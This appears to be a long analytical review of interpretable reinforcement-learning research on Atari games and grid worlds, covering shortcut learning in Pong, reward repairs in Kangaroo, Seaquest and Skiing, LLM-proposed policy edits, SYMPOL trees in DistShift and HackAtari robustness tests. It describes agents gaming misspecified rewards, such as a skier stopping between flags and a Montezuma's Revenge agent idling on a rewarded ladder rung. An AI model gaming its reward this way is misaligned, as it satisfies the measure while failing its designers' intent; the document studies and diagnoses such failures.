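The differences keep the trees short. If a tree has the difference between the heights of the paddle and the ball, it needs only one test to check whether the paddle is above the ball. Without it, the tree needs separate tests for each band of the court, such as whether the ball is above 100 and the paddle below 100, then whether the ball is above 90 and the paddle below 90, and so on.

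Finally, INTERPRETER converts each test into an if-else statement and merges redundant branches. This step involves no learning, so the program chooses the same moves as the tree. One program for Pong scored 15.5. In condensed form, with the joystick commands translated into paddle movements, it is:

```
gap = Player.y - Ball.y

if gap <= -0.59:
    if Ball.x <= -0.61:    up
    elif gap <= -0.81:     down
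    else:                  stay
elif Ball.x <= 0.05:
    if Enemy.y <= 0.25:    down    # the line to edit
    else:                  up
elif Ball.x - Ball.y > -0.20 and gap > -0.43:
                           up
else:                      stay
```

"Player" is the agent's paddle, on the right of the screen, and "Enemy" is the opponent's. The numbers are rescaled positions rather than pixels, and y increases down the screen, so a negative gap means that the paddle is above the ball. The opponent appears in one of the six conditions. Kohler and colleagues replaced its height with the ball's:

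```
before:  if Enemy.y <= 0.25:
after:   if Ball.y <= 0.25:
```

The edited program scored about as well as the original in normal Pong, and its performance did not drop against the frozen opponent in LazyEnemy. The first result is expected because the two heights are correlated. They typically differ by about 4 pixels on a 156-pixel court, so the old and new tests should disagree only when the threshold falls in that gap, which happens in roughly 2 or 3% of frames. The LazyEnemy result is more useful. The edited program cannot depend on the opponent because it contains no reference to it, and the test shows that it can also handle the shots a frozen opponent produces.

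However, this program doesn't follow the opponent's paddle the way the SCoBot's branch suggested. It uses the opponent's position only when the ball is roughly on the opponent's half of the court. In that case, the agent's paddle moves up if the opponent is low on the screen and down otherwise, so it often moves away from the opponent's height. This looks like a way of choosing where to wait. Once the ball reaches the agent's half, the program uses only the positions of the ball and its own paddle. Kohler and colleagues also ranked the inputs of a 16-node Pong program by importance, and the distance between the agent's paddle and the ball came first. Their edit therefore removes a dependence on the opponent, but probably a milder one than the SCoBot's.

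The edit takes seconds and the distillation takes a few minutes on a laptop processor, but someone must first train the network. Editing also requires more knowledge than pruning does, because the editor must find the faulty line, understand what it does, and choose a replacement that works with the same threshold. This is unusually easy in Pong because the opponent's height and the ball's height are nearly interchangeable.

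Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to compare the program with three other kinds of readable policy for Pong. The participants rated the program highest for explainability, interpretability, trust and ease of correction. But the researchers told them in the questionnaire that they didn't need to read the policies carefully, and didn't ask them to correct one. The study therefore measured first impressions, not how often people would find the faulty line.

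Editing the program also leaves the network unchanged, so a company that deploys the network still has whatever fault it had. The company could train a network to imitate the edited program, but would then need to test that network too. Deploying the edited program is simpler and is reasonable in Pong, where programs with as few as 16 nodes outscored the networks they were trained from. In Tennis, no single program with up to 64 nodes matched the network it was trained from, so deploying one would reduce performance somewhat.

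In a longer program, an edit may also cause the unedited branches to respond badly. When the edit changes the agent's moves, the agent can reach situations that were missing from the data used to fit those branches.

### Paying the agent to stay level with the ball

The remaining repair leaves the vocabulary and the policy alone and changes the reward. Delfosse and colleagues describe an extra reward that grows as the agent's paddle gets closer to the ball's height. One way to write this is

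R_new = R − α × |height of the agent's paddle − height of the ball|

where R is the usual reward for winning and losing points, and α is a positive number that sets how much the distance matters.

They introduced this reward because a beginner in Pong rarely wins a point and therefore gets little information about what works. The two ends of the paddle that produce winning shots cover only 6 pixels of the 156-pixel court. The opponent still catches about 22% of these shots, so the chance of success per attempt is

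6/156 × 0.78 ≈ 0.03

An agent that moves at random would need about 33 attempts of around 60 steps each, or roughly 2,000 steps, to make a winning shot. In the experiment, it took about 2,230. With the extra reward, a beginner made a winning shot about every 820 steps.

Adding a reward is the repair with the least evidence behind it. Delfosse and colleagues say that agents trained with the extra reward do not rely on the opponent, but they give no scores from a modified game. There is also reason to doubt the claim, because the shortcut earns most of the extra reward too. An agent that keeps its paddle level with the opponent's is typically about 4 pixels from the ball's height, whereas a paddle and ball at random heights would be 52 pixels apart on average. The shortcut therefore achieves more than 90% of the improvement that perfect tracking would bring.

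The extra reward could still work because it penalizes that 4-pixel error at every step. This gives following the ball a small but constant advantage, whereas the original reward hardly distinguished the two strategies. Whether the advantage is large enough probably depends on α and on how long the agent trains.

A large α, however, might lead the agent to settle for long rallies of flat shots, because it earns the most extra reward when the middle of its paddle is level with the ball but wins points by hitting the ball with the ends. The designers would then have replaced a shortcut with a misspecified reward. They could instead reward each reduction in the distance and penalize each increase by the same amount. If later rewards are not discounted, these rewards and penalties add up to the distance at the start of the rally minus the distance at the end, so prolonging the rally earns no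 extra reward.

This repair does have two advantages. The designer needs to know only that the ball matters, not that the agent was using the opponent. The repair should also be usable with pixel agents, which have no list of concepts to prune and no program to edit. The training software would need the positions of the ball and paddle to calculate the reward, but the agent's only input could still be the screen.

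Another option for pixel agents is to vary the game during training so that the opponent's paddle is often misleading. *JAXtari* recommends this kind of training to reduce shortcuts, since its games can change their rules and appearance with almost no overhead. The designer still has to decide what to vary, because changing the colours would leave the shortcut intact if the opponent behaved normally in every version.

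### Letting a language model propose the edits

Editing by hand requires a person who can find the faulty line. *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a language model and uses automatic tests to decide which edits to keep. The policy is a knowledge base, a structured file of facts, conditions, rules and goals. In household tasks, it might contain the fact that cabinets open and a rule for when to open one. Ordinary software checks the rules in order of priority and carries out the first one that applies. The language model works only between rounds of play and never chooses the agent's actions.

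Suppose that the agent carries a cup to a closed cabinet and keeps trying to put it inside. The language model reads the record of this failure and proposes a rule: if the agent is holding the right object at the right container, and the container is closed, open it. The software first checks that the rule is well formed and mentions only conditions and actions that exist. It then tries the edited policy on two sets of tasks. The focused set contains the kind of failure that the edit should fix, and the protected set contains tasks that the agent could already do. If K is the old knowledge base, K′ the edited one, and M the success rate, the software keeps the edit when

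M_protected(K′) ≥ M_protected(K) and M_focused(K′) > M_focused(K)

It also accepts a tie on the focused set if the edit improves another measure chosen in advance, such as the number of invalid actions.

Cao and colleagues' main demonstration uses ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that the agent does through text commands. They started with no task rules and used GPT-5.5 to propose edits.

| Round | Rules added | Tasks repaired | Games solved, out of 134 |
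|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | Finding objects and putting them somewhere | 41 |
| 2 | 2 | Examining an object under a lamp | 59 |
| 3 | 3 | Cleaning, heating and cooling objects | 134 |

No round broke a type of task that an earlier round had repaired. GPT-4o, a weaker model, at first proposed malformed or overly narrow rules and did not produce a working policy. It solved all 134 games in ten edits after the researchers gave it an explicit description of the kinds of high-level plans the software could carry out.

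The perfect score is less convincing as evidence that the policy would handle new tasks well, because in the GPT-4o run the software checked every edit on the same 134 games that supplied the final score. Cao and colleagues say the result shows success on a fixed set of tasks and should not be read as open-ended generalization. They also prove that an accepted edit cannot lower the success rate on the protected set, but the proof does not cover tasks outside that set.

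Results on other tasks were more mixed. The system completed 68 of 75 simulated robot-arm trials. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it bought a suitable product in 52% of sessions, compared with 51% for the best earlier method. Product listings often omit the detail that determines whether an item is suitable, and editing the rules cannot supply it.

*JAXtari* cites this system as a way to repair shortcuts, but Cao and colleagues' main experiments don't include Atari games, and the failures they repaired were easy to notice because the agent failed its task, such as putting a cup in a cabinet. The Pong agent wins despite its shortcut. If both sets of tests contained only normal Pong, replacing the opponent's height with the ball's would barely change the score, so the software would reject the edit unless the score rose by chance. It would accept the edit if the focused set contained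 games against a frozen opponent, but someone would have to suspect the shortcut before adding those games.

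## Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing: games whose reward favours the wrong behaviour

In Pong, the reward was correct, but the agents relied on a poor cue. In Kangaroo and Seaquest, agents scored points by fighting, which the rules allow, and neglected the rescue that the game's manual describes. Skiing's own reward was reasonable but came too late for the agent to learn from it. The first extra reward that Delfosse and colleagues added led the agent to stop between two flags and stay there.

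### Kangaroo: a branch that ends in a punch

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo must climb from the ground floor to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. Punching a monkey earns points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tended to stay on the ground floor and punch monkeys, because, they argue, punching earns more total reward than climbing.

On the poster for their paper, Delfosse and colleagues show part of a SCoBot's tree for Kangaroo. In words, it includes these tests:

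- One of the fruits lies to the left of position 42.
- The horizontal distance to the joey is more than 36 pixels.
- The vertical distance to one of the ladders is above −50 pixels.
- A second monkey has a position above zero, which probably just means that it is on the screen.
- The horizontal distance to the first monkey is less than seven pixels.

When the last test succeeds, the kangaroo punches.

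This branch is weaker evidence than the paddle comparison in Pong, because an agent heading for the joey would also have to deal with a monkey at that distance. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026), the language model GPT-4o lists the skills needed to solve Kangaroo, including avoiding monkeys by dodging or punching them. The branch also tests the distances to the joey and to a ladder, which a reader could take as a sign that the agent is trying to climb. The reader would have to check the rest of the tree or watch where the kangaroo goes to see that it isn't.

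Kohler and colleagues ranked the inputs of a 16-node Kangaroo program by importance and found that the joey was not among the most important. They then watched the program and the network it came from play the game, and saw both fighting monkeys.

### Paying for the route to the joey

To repair the agent, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey. Their code first works out which of the four floors the kangaroo is on. If dx and dy are the number of pixels she has moved since the last step, with y increasing down the screen, the extra reward is

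- dx − dy/5 on the ground floor and two floors above it
- −dx − dy/5 on the other two floors

The kangaroo therefore earns reward for walking right on the ground floor, left on the next, and so on to the top. Climbing the 48 pixels between two floors earns about 10, while walking 100 pixels in the rewarded direction earns 100. Walking back and forth earns nothing overall, because each step back cancels a step forward.

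*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* includes a reward function that GPT-4o wrote to teach an agent to climb in Kangaroo. It gives 0.1 for every step on which the kangaroo moves up and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for coming down. An agent could therefore collect reward indefinitely by going up and down the same ladder. The function is meant to train only one of several skills, and a separate controller chooses between them, which might limit the effect of this flaw.

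Delfosse and colleagues' version has a smaller loophole of the same kind. The extra reward is zero just after the kangaroo "crashes", which presumably means it loses a life. This stops the return to the start from counting as a large step backwards, but it also lets an agent keep the reward for a climb that ended in death and earn it again with the next life.

The results show how little the score says about the rescue:

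| Player | Average score | Human-normalized score | Completes the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoBots with extra reward and pruning | 4,050 | 134 | Yes |
| SCoBots, full concept vocabulary | 2,777 | 91 | No |
| Pixel agents | 790 | 25 | No |
| Human reference | 3,035 | 100 | – |
| Random play | 52 | 0 | – |

The unrepaired SCoBots came within 10% of the human reference without finishing the level.

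The repaired agents completed the level in 100% of the tests, but the extra reward may not be the only cause. Delfosse and colleagues also removed every action that combines a punch with a movement, leaving the plain punch as the only punching action. With fewer ways to punch, the agents might have learned to fight less even without the extra reward.

If the averages count only the game's own points, the scores also conflict with the explanation that punching earns more than climbing, because the agents that climbed scored higher than the ones that punched. The unrepaired agents would then have failed to find the best policy even by the game's own scoring, perhaps because a monkey comes within reach almost at once while the joey is several floors away. Longer training might fix that, but if punching really were the best way to score, it would only make an agent better at punching.

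The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Each agent type had only three training runs, and the unrepaired agents' scores varied by about 1,300 points. Pixel agents averaged 13,297 on an older version of the game that doesn't repeat actions at random, so scores far higher than the repaired agents' are possible. Delfosse and colleagues don't say how the pixel agents earned those scores. If they did it by punching, the original explanation would be much more plausible.

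### Seaquest: shooting sharks while divers wait

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that can fire torpedoes at sharks and enemy submarines. In the manual, the player's task is to pick up as many divers as possible and bring them to the surface. The submarine must also surface before its oxygen runs out. According to *HackAtari*, by Delfosse and colleagues, a player forced to surface with fewer than six divers on board loses one diver.

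Kohler and colleagues say that Seaquest rewards kills but gives nothing for saving each diver. According to the documentation of Gym, a library of training environments, the player initially earns 20 points for killing a shark or enemy submarine and 50 for rescuing a diver. Both values rise as the player keeps surfacing, up to 90 for a kill and 1,000 for a diver. Both accounts can be true if the game awards points for divers only when the player's submarine surfaces with a full load of six.

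On that reading, the first full load earns 6 × 50 = 300 points, as much as 15 kills. At the maximum values, a full load earns 6,000 points, or about 67 kills. A skilled player who cared only about the score would therefore rescue divers. The human reference score is 20,182 points, while the pixel agents of Delfosse and colleagues averaged 837. The agents seem to have learned to kill enemies for immediate points but never to deliver full loads of divers, which earn more.

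Kohler and colleagues repaired their 32-node Seaquest program by adding one rule at the top:

```
if diver_0.x > 0:
    return "UP"
```

The test appears to check whether a diver is present, since an absent object would probably have a position of zero. The edited program saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% for the original.

They do not report how the edit changed the score, which could have risen or fallen. The new rule comes first, so whenever it applies, the submarine moves up without firing and the rest of the program is skipped. This reduces the number of kills, but regular trips to the surface refill the oxygen and may keep the submarine alive longer, and the game gives bonus points for oxygen left over on surfacing.

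Saving at least one diver is also a weak measure of success when the goal is to save as many as possible. If the rule sends the submarine up as soon as it has one diver, the submarine may never collect six. The repair would then do well on the researchers' measure while preventing the full rescue that the game rewards. A better rule might send the submarine up only when it has six divers or is low on oxygen. The concept vocabulary would need to include both the diver count and the oxygen level. Kohler and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn to respond to its oxygen level if the object list leaves it out.

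### Skiing: a reward for staying between the flags

In Skiing, the skier must pass through every gate as fast as possible, according to the documentation from Farama, which maintains the game software. Each missed gate adds five seconds. During the run, the agent loses between 3 and 7 points at every step for the time that has passed. Only a large reward at the end reflects how many gates it passed.

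This reward matches the designers' intention, but it arrives as a single number at the end, so the agent can't easily tell which turns earned it. Discounting makes this worse. Delfosse and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, of its value. Both the pixel agents and the unguided SCoBots averaged −23,004, worse than random play at −17,098.

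To give the agent earlier feedback, they first added a term for the horizontal distances to the next two flags:

R₁ = Dₓ(skier, left flag) + Dₓ(skier, right flag)

If the distances are unsigned, the formula as printed would reward the skier for being far from the flags. The reward was meant to bring the skier between them, so the distances presumably count as a penalty, −R₁.

An example shows why this penalty encourages the skier to stop. Suppose the flags are at horizontal positions 60 and 92. A skier at 76 is 16 pixels from each, so the penalty is 32. At 70, the distances are 10 and 22, and the penalty is still 32. Anywhere between the flags, the distances add up to the width of the gate, which is the smallest possible total. Outside the gate, the total is larger, reaching 48 at position 100.

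The term ignores how far down the slope the skier is. A skier who stops just above the gate, at horizontal position 76, keeps the smallest penalty at every step. If the skier goes through, the penalty is measured from the next pair of flags. If those are at 100 and 132, it jumps to 24 + 56 = 80 and falls back to 32 only once the skier has moved 24 pixels to the right. Stopping avoids this increase. It also delays the finish, which would end all the penalties, but a finish hundreds of steps away counts for almost nothing. The agent that Delfosse and colleagues trained with this term learned to stop between the flags.

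They corrected the new fault with a second term, the skier's speed down the slope:

R₂ = V_y(skier)

A stopped skier gets no reward from R₂. Speed is measured in pixels per step, so its sum over a run is the distance travelled. R₂ therefore rewards progress down the slope, much as the extra reward in Kangaroo rewards progress along the route. The skier may still stop if speed has too little weight relative to the other term, or race straight down and miss the gates if it has too much.

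The paper's main text gives a different version of the first term, based on the change in distance since the previous step. In that version, a skier who stops earns zero instead of the best available amount, which removes much of the reason to stop. Delfosse and colleagues don't explain why the two versions differ, so it is unclear how much of the fix came from the speed term.

With both terms, the agents averaged −6,530, a normalized score of 83. This is below the human reference of −4,336, although Delfosse and colleagues describe it as reaching human scores. If the score is in hundredths of a second, as its size suggests, the agents were about 22 seconds slower than the human reference, equivalent to missing four more gates.

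*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar failure in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues on Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to cross a ladder to fetch a key. It was trained with a learned reward function, which gave reward wherever the player seemed likely to earn points soon, including on the top rung of the ladder. Completing the level would have ended the game and the supply of reward, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The skier between the flags could likewise keep collecting reward for being close to success as long as it never moved on.

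### What the readable policies added

In Kangaroo and Skiing, the readable policy was little help in finding the fault. Watching a few episodes would have shown that the Kangaroo agent punches monkeys, and even sooner that the skier stays still. The fault is harder to see in Pong, where an agent that follows the opponent's paddle looks much like one that follows the ball.

Reading the program helped more in Seaquest, because it can show what is missing from the whole policy. The original program has 13 lines that return a move, and 11 of those moves fire a torpedo. Two of its tests compare a diver's position with a shark's, but none compares it with the submarine's. The rescues in 18.6% of games were therefore probably accidents, though someone watching one of those games might have thought the agent was trying to save divers.

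Even this short program is hard to follow in places. One test subtracts an enemy submarine's vertical position from the player's horizontal position, and the result is hard to interpret. Kohler and colleagues argue that differences between two quantities are still easy to understand because they represent things like distances. This is true of the paddle and the ball in Pong, but some of the pairs that INTERPRETER tries make no sense together.

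The named concepts were more useful for repair. Delfosse and colleagues could write the Kangaroo and Skiing rewards in a few lines because the software already measured positions and speeds. But a pixel agent could also learn from these extra rewards, as in Pong. Of the three repairs, only the Seaquest edit required a readable policy.

### Why moving an object would not expose the fault

The reward in Seaquest is misspecified because it ranks some outcomes differently from the manual. Suppose one player shoots eleven sharks and saves nobody, while another shoots ten and brings up one diver. If the game awards points for divers only when the load is full, the first player scores 220 and the second 200, although the manual's goal favours the second. The reward in Kangaroo is also misspecified if punching does earn more than climbing. In Skiing, the misspecified reward is R₁, which the researchers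 added, not the game's own reward.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes between reward hacking caused by a flawed reward and reward hacking that exploits a bug or a missing rule in the environment. Punching monkeys and shooting sharks belong to the first kind, since both are ordinary play. The usual remedy is to revise the reward. Removing the monkeys would also stop the punching, but it would change the game.

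Measuring levels completed, divers saved or gates passed in the original games exposes faults in the Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing agents that the score does not. Freezing the opponent in Pong lowered the score because it made the agents' cue misleading, but these agents depend on no such cue. *JAXtari* has a version of Kangaroo that pins the joey in place, and an agent that never leaves the ground floor would probably score about the same in it. Moving the monkeys would not reveal the fault either, because an agent that is good at punching them would follow them. The agent pursues the same points in the original and modified games, and the score counts those points as success.

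A modified game can still help to explain the failure. *JAXtari* includes a version of Kangaroo without monkeys. If an unrepaired agent climbed to the joey in this version, it would already have had the skill and punched monkeys in the original game because that earned reward. If it wandered around the ground floor, it had probably never learned the route.

Moving the game's objects could also expose a fault in the repair. The extra reward in Kangaroo depends on the floor and the direction of movement, not on the position of the joey or the ladders. An agent trained with it may have learned to walk right on the ground floor regardless of where the ladder is. *JAXtari* can mirror the ladders horizontally, and an agent that had learned only the direction would then walk away from the first ladder.

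## A grid world with a fixed goal: a failure predicted from a decision tree

Anyone who watched the Kangaroo agent play could see its fault. But in a small grid world called DistShift, an agent reached its goal consistently, and its decision tree gave the first sign that it would fail elsewhere. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained this tree with SYMPOL, a method that learns a decision tree directly from reward. Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), presents the same case study.

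### Training a tree without a teacher

In distillation, people read a different policy from the one that learned the task, and the two can differ widely in quality. In Pendulum, where the agent swings a pole upright, Marton and colleagues trained neural networks that scored −169 on average, but small trees distilled from those networks averaged −1,251. SYMPOL avoids this gap because it trains the same tree that people read. Its trees averaged −305 during validation and −323 in the final test.

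Gradient training works by making many small adjustments, each in the direction that raises the reward. A tree's tests are all-or-nothing, so a small adjustment usually changes nothing and gives no direction. Suppose an input x is 1 if there is lava straight ahead and 0 if there isn't, and a test compares it with a threshold t of 0.5. SYMPOL computes the test's answer as

answer = round( 1 / (1 + e^−(x − t)) )

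With lava ahead, the fraction is 0.62, which rounds to 1, or "yes". Without lava, it is 0.38, which rounds to 0. The agent always acts on the rounded answer, but the training algorithm uses the slope of the smooth, unrounded curve to adjust the threshold, a trick called a straight-through operator. The choice of input works similarly. Each test holds a score for every possible input and uses only the input with the highest score, but training adjusts the scores as if the choice were gradual.

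According to Marton, the gradient can at best indicate whether a test's current input is suitable, not which other input would be better, so choosing inputs involves much trial and error. Training is also unstable because a change near the top of the tree can redirect every decision below it. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. Even so, its trees averaged −57 in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, where neural networks averaged 241.

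### A route that happens to end at the goal

DistShift is one of the small grid tasks in MiniGrid. The agent starts in the top-left corner and must reach a green square in the top-right corner without stepping into lava, according to the Farama Foundation's *Dist Shift* page. It can turn left, turn right or move forward. During training, the goal and the lava were in the same places in every episode.

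The agent normally sees a 7 × 7 square of cells, but Marton and colleagues reduced this to 3 × 3 to make the tree easier to draw. The agent then sees the cells immediately to its left and right and the two rows in front of it. Each test in the tree checks whether a particular object is in a particular cell of this view.

They summarize the learned tree as two habits. The agent keeps an empty cell on its left, which makes it follow the wall in this room, and it doesn't step into lava. It has not learned to go around lava. They don't mention the goal in their summary.

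A route that fits this summary goes down the left side of the room, with the wall on the agent's right and open floor on its left. The agent turns left at the bottom and follows the bottom wall, then turns left again and follows the room's right wall up to the corner. It enters the goal there because the goal is at the end of its route.

The scores suggest a detour of this kind. For a related lava task, the Farama Foundation gives the reward for success as

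1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed)

SYMPOL averaged 0.939 on DistShift, and the best distilled trees averaged 0.954. If DistShift uses the same formula and every run succeeded, SYMPOL's agents took about a third more steps than those trees.

Given these two habits, the agent should walk past the goal if it is beside the route instead of at the end. It should also stop if lava blocks the route, because it can avoid stepping into lava but can't go around it.

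### Moving the goal and the lava

Marton and colleagues then built test levels with the goal in a random place and the lava in varying places. In the first of two episodes they illustrate, the agent follows the wall and gets stuck at the lava. In the second, it reaches a point where the goal is immediately to its left, walks past, and gets stuck at the lava further on. The goal was then within the agent's small field of view, so its limited view can't explain why it missed the goal.

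Both failures match the reading of the tree. However, the researchers don't report how many levels they tried or how often the agent failed.

They also say that policies without a readable form "exhibit the same behavior", but give no figures for this. The networks probably failed when the goal moved, since they had trained on the same fixed level. They are less likely to have failed by following the wall. Under the same formula, their average score of 0.951 means they took about a fifth fewer steps than SYMPOL's trees, so they seem to have followed a shorter route. A reader of the tree may therefore be able to predict that a network will fail, but not how.

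Marton and colleagues call the fault goal misgeneralization, but a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues is a clearer example. They trained an agent with a piece of cheese in the upper right of the maze, and it learned to navigate to that corner instead of to the cheese. The term requires an agent to act capably. The DistShift agent does so when it follows the wall past the goal, but not when it gets stuck at the lava, so "shortcut" seems a safer label for its reliance on the wall.

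### The retrained tree still has a gap

Marton and colleagues next retrained SYMPOL with the goal and lava in random places, a form of training on varied levels that researchers have also used in CoinRun. They report that the new tree solves the randomized task. They printed it as code, which in condensed form is:

```
if goal on the left:                  turn left
elif goal on the right:               turn right
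elif wall two cells ahead:
    if goal diagonally ahead, right:
        if lava on the right:         turn left
        else:                         move forward    # lava ahead?
    elif goal straight ahead:         move forward
    else:                             turn left
elif lava straight ahead:             turn right
else:                                 move forward
```

Four of the seven tests now check for the goal. This agent turns towards the goal when it is on the agent's left, whereas the earlier agent walked past it. On the next step the goal is straight ahead, and the agent moves onto it.

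Marton and colleagues describe this agent as having learned to avoid lava, but one branch of its decision tree doesn't check for lava straight ahead. The agent will move forward into lava if there is a wall behind the lava, the goal is immediately to the right of the lava, and there is no lava on the agent's right. The training levels may never have contained this arrangement, or contained it too rarely to affect what the agent learned.

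The code also suggests that the agent would have trouble in a large room. If it started in the middle of an empty one, it would walk straight until a wall was two cells ahead, turn left, and repeat this until it was circling the room one cell away from the walls. It sees only one cell to either side, so it would never find a goal in the middle unless its first straight run passed it. In a small room, the same loop passes close to almost everything.

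Both predictions come from the code alone, and someone could check them by building two levels. They are more specific than the original prediction that the agent would fail if the goal or lava moved.

### How much the first prediction was worth

A prediction made before a test is better evidence than an explanation found afterwards, because the explanation can be fitted to the result. Someone who has already watched the Kangaroo agent punch monkeys could easily read too much into the branch that ends in a punch. The reader of the DistShift tree had to predict what the agent would do in levels it had not yet seen, and could have been wrong.

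Delfosse and colleagues also read the Pong policy before testing it, but they reported only a single path through the tree. Marton and colleagues described the whole policy. A single path could not have established their claim that something was missing from it.

Still, this prediction was unlikely to be wrong, and anyone who knew the training setup could have predicted a failure without seeing the tree. The start, the goal and the lava never moved during training, so an agent could have earned full reward by repeating a fixed list of moves. "Follow the wall to the corner" worked as well as "reach the green square" in every training level.

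The failure would also have been easy to find by testing. Marton and colleagues only moved the goal and the lava in their own test, and most testers would try those changes first. They nevertheless argue that without a readable policy, people would need outside tools or "complex test cases" to detect the failure. The task's designers intended it to test generalization and supplied two slightly different versions, one for training and one for testing.

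The tree could add more if people used it to predict where the agent would succeed. If the agent follows the wall along the bottom of the room, it should still reach a goal placed in the bottom-right corner, because its route passes through that cell. Someone who knew only that the goal had been fixed during training would probably expect the agent to fail there. An experimenter could give one group the tree and another group only the training level, then ask both to predict the results in a mixture of new levels. The difference in accuracy would measure what the tree contributes. Marton and colleagues didn't run such a comparison.

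The case also doesn't show that SYMPOL was necessary. The trees distilled from networks scored between 0.952 and 0.954 in DistShift, at least as high as the networks. Someone deploying one of those trees could have read it just as reliably, since the tree would be the policy in use. SYMPOL's advantage is clearer in tasks like Pendulum, where distillation produced much worse policies.

### How large could the tree grow before the reading failed?

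SYMPOL's trees in these experiments could apply up to seven tests before choosing an action, which allows at most 127 tests and 128 final actions, or 255 nodes. After software removed redundant branches, the trees for five control tasks, such as Pendulum and LunarLander, averaged 50.5 nodes. The distilled trees, with up to eight tests in a row, averaged 291.6. Marton and colleagues left the MiniGrid trees out of this comparison because simplifying them automatically requires more complicated rules. For example, a cell that contains a wall can't also contain lava, so a later test for lava there is redundant.

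The researchers didn't measure how well people read trees of different sizes, but even a small tree can be misread. The retrained DistShift tree has only 15 nodes, yet their description of it overlooks the branch that can lead into lava.

How large a tree can get and still be useful also depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone could check whether even a thousand-node tree ever tests for the goal by searching its text for the word "goal". Finding no such test would be strong evidence that the agent can't recognize the goal, though finding one wouldn't show that the agent pursues it. To find out whether the agent can step into lava, software could list every branch that ends in "move forward" without ruling out lava ahead. In SYMPOL's largest possible tree, it would have to check at most 128 branches.

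It is much harder to tell from the tree whether the agent will reach the goal, because each move changes what the agent sees next. Even with 15 nodes, a reader has to imagine a room and trace the agent's path through it step by step. With a few hundred nodes, running the agent in many levels would probably be quicker and more reliable.

Readers who concentrate on the top of the retrained DistShift tree to save time would miss the unchecked step into lava, which comes after five tests, at the bottom. In contrast, Marton and colleagues show a 59-node tree for CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, and note that its main logic is in the upper levels. Many of the lower tests in that tree concern the cart's position, which the agent doesn't need to solve the task.

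## Modified Atari games: testing which cues agents use

A tester can easily move the goal in DistShift, but Atari games are harder to change because their source code is proprietary. HackAtari, the software behind the LazyEnemy test in Pong, avoids this problem by changing values in the console's memory while the game runs. Blüml and colleagues used it to test whether agents in other games are as fragile as the Pong agents. They argue that an agent must have learned a shortcut if it fails after a change that makes the game easier for people.

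### Changing a game through its memory

An Atari game keeps its current state, such as the position of each paddle, in memory cells that it reads and updates as it runs. To create LazyEnemy, Blüml and colleagues found the cell that controls the ball's horizontal speed. A positive value means that the ball is moving towards the agent. In outline, HackAtari then applies this rule at every step:

```
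if ball.speed_x > 0:
    enemy.y = previous_enemy.y
```

The game still calculates where the opponent should move, but HackAtari keeps putting the opponent back until the agent hits the ball and its speed becomes negative.

HackAtari offers more than 224 variations across over 33 games. One stops all the cars in Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Another changes the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, and a third moves the protective shields in Space Invaders sideways by one pixel. These changes add almost no computing time, but they can only affect what the game stores in memory. As *JAXtari* points out, Kangaroo doesn't store the positions of its ladders there, so HackAtari can remove the monkeys but can't move the ladders.

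### Six algorithms and seventeen games

Blüml and colleagues tested pixel agents trained with the same six algorithms as in their Pong experiment, as well as SCoBots and several other object-centric agents. The agents had trained only on the normal games and did not learn during the tests. The paper covers 17 games with one to four variations each. The main text gives a total of 30 variations, but a figure caption gives 32, which seems correct because the appendix lists 32 by name.

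Every type of agent did worse on average in the modified games. For 15 of the games, the researchers chose one variation to compare with human play. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of these 15. It still averaged better than human experts, because it had scored far above them in the original versions of some games. In Space Invaders, for example, its score fell from 11,514 to 8,252, about five times the expert reference.

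SCoBots had the smallest drop, about 20% overall, and lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. Part of this advantage comes from taking their object lists from the console's memory, where a boxer has the same position whatever colour it is. When HackAtari turned the agent's boxer red, the PPO pixel agents fell from 99 points to −1, while agents with object lists were unaffected. A SCoBot that had to find the boxer in a camera image might not do as well. When the researchers changed the gameplay instead of the colours, the object-centric agents also lost much of their score in most games.

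Blüml and colleagues conclude that an agent's architecture affects its robustness more than its training algorithm does. However, they describe the PPO agents inconsistently. They write in the main text that every pixel agent except IMPALA used the same simple network, but in the appendix that PPO used an IMPALA-style network. If the appendix is right, the network probably doesn't explain IMPALA's robustness, because PPO had a similar one and did much worse.

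### How people played the same games

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and assigned each person to one game. Participants practised the normal version for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores. Finally, they played the modified version for 15 minutes. They received £7, plus up to £3 for scoring well in the last two phases.

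The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. The appendix supports 128 and doesn't explain the figure of 134. It reports that 160 people took part and that the researchers excluded those who stopped playing, skipped a phase or had technical problems. With 128 people, each game had eight or nine players on average.

The average human score rose in 13 of the 15 games. It fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the modified version adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and fell more in Ms. Pac-Man. The table shows scores for seven of the games, first in the normal version and then in the modified one.

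| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 0 → 1 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 70 → 0 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 2 → 1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 244 → 202 |
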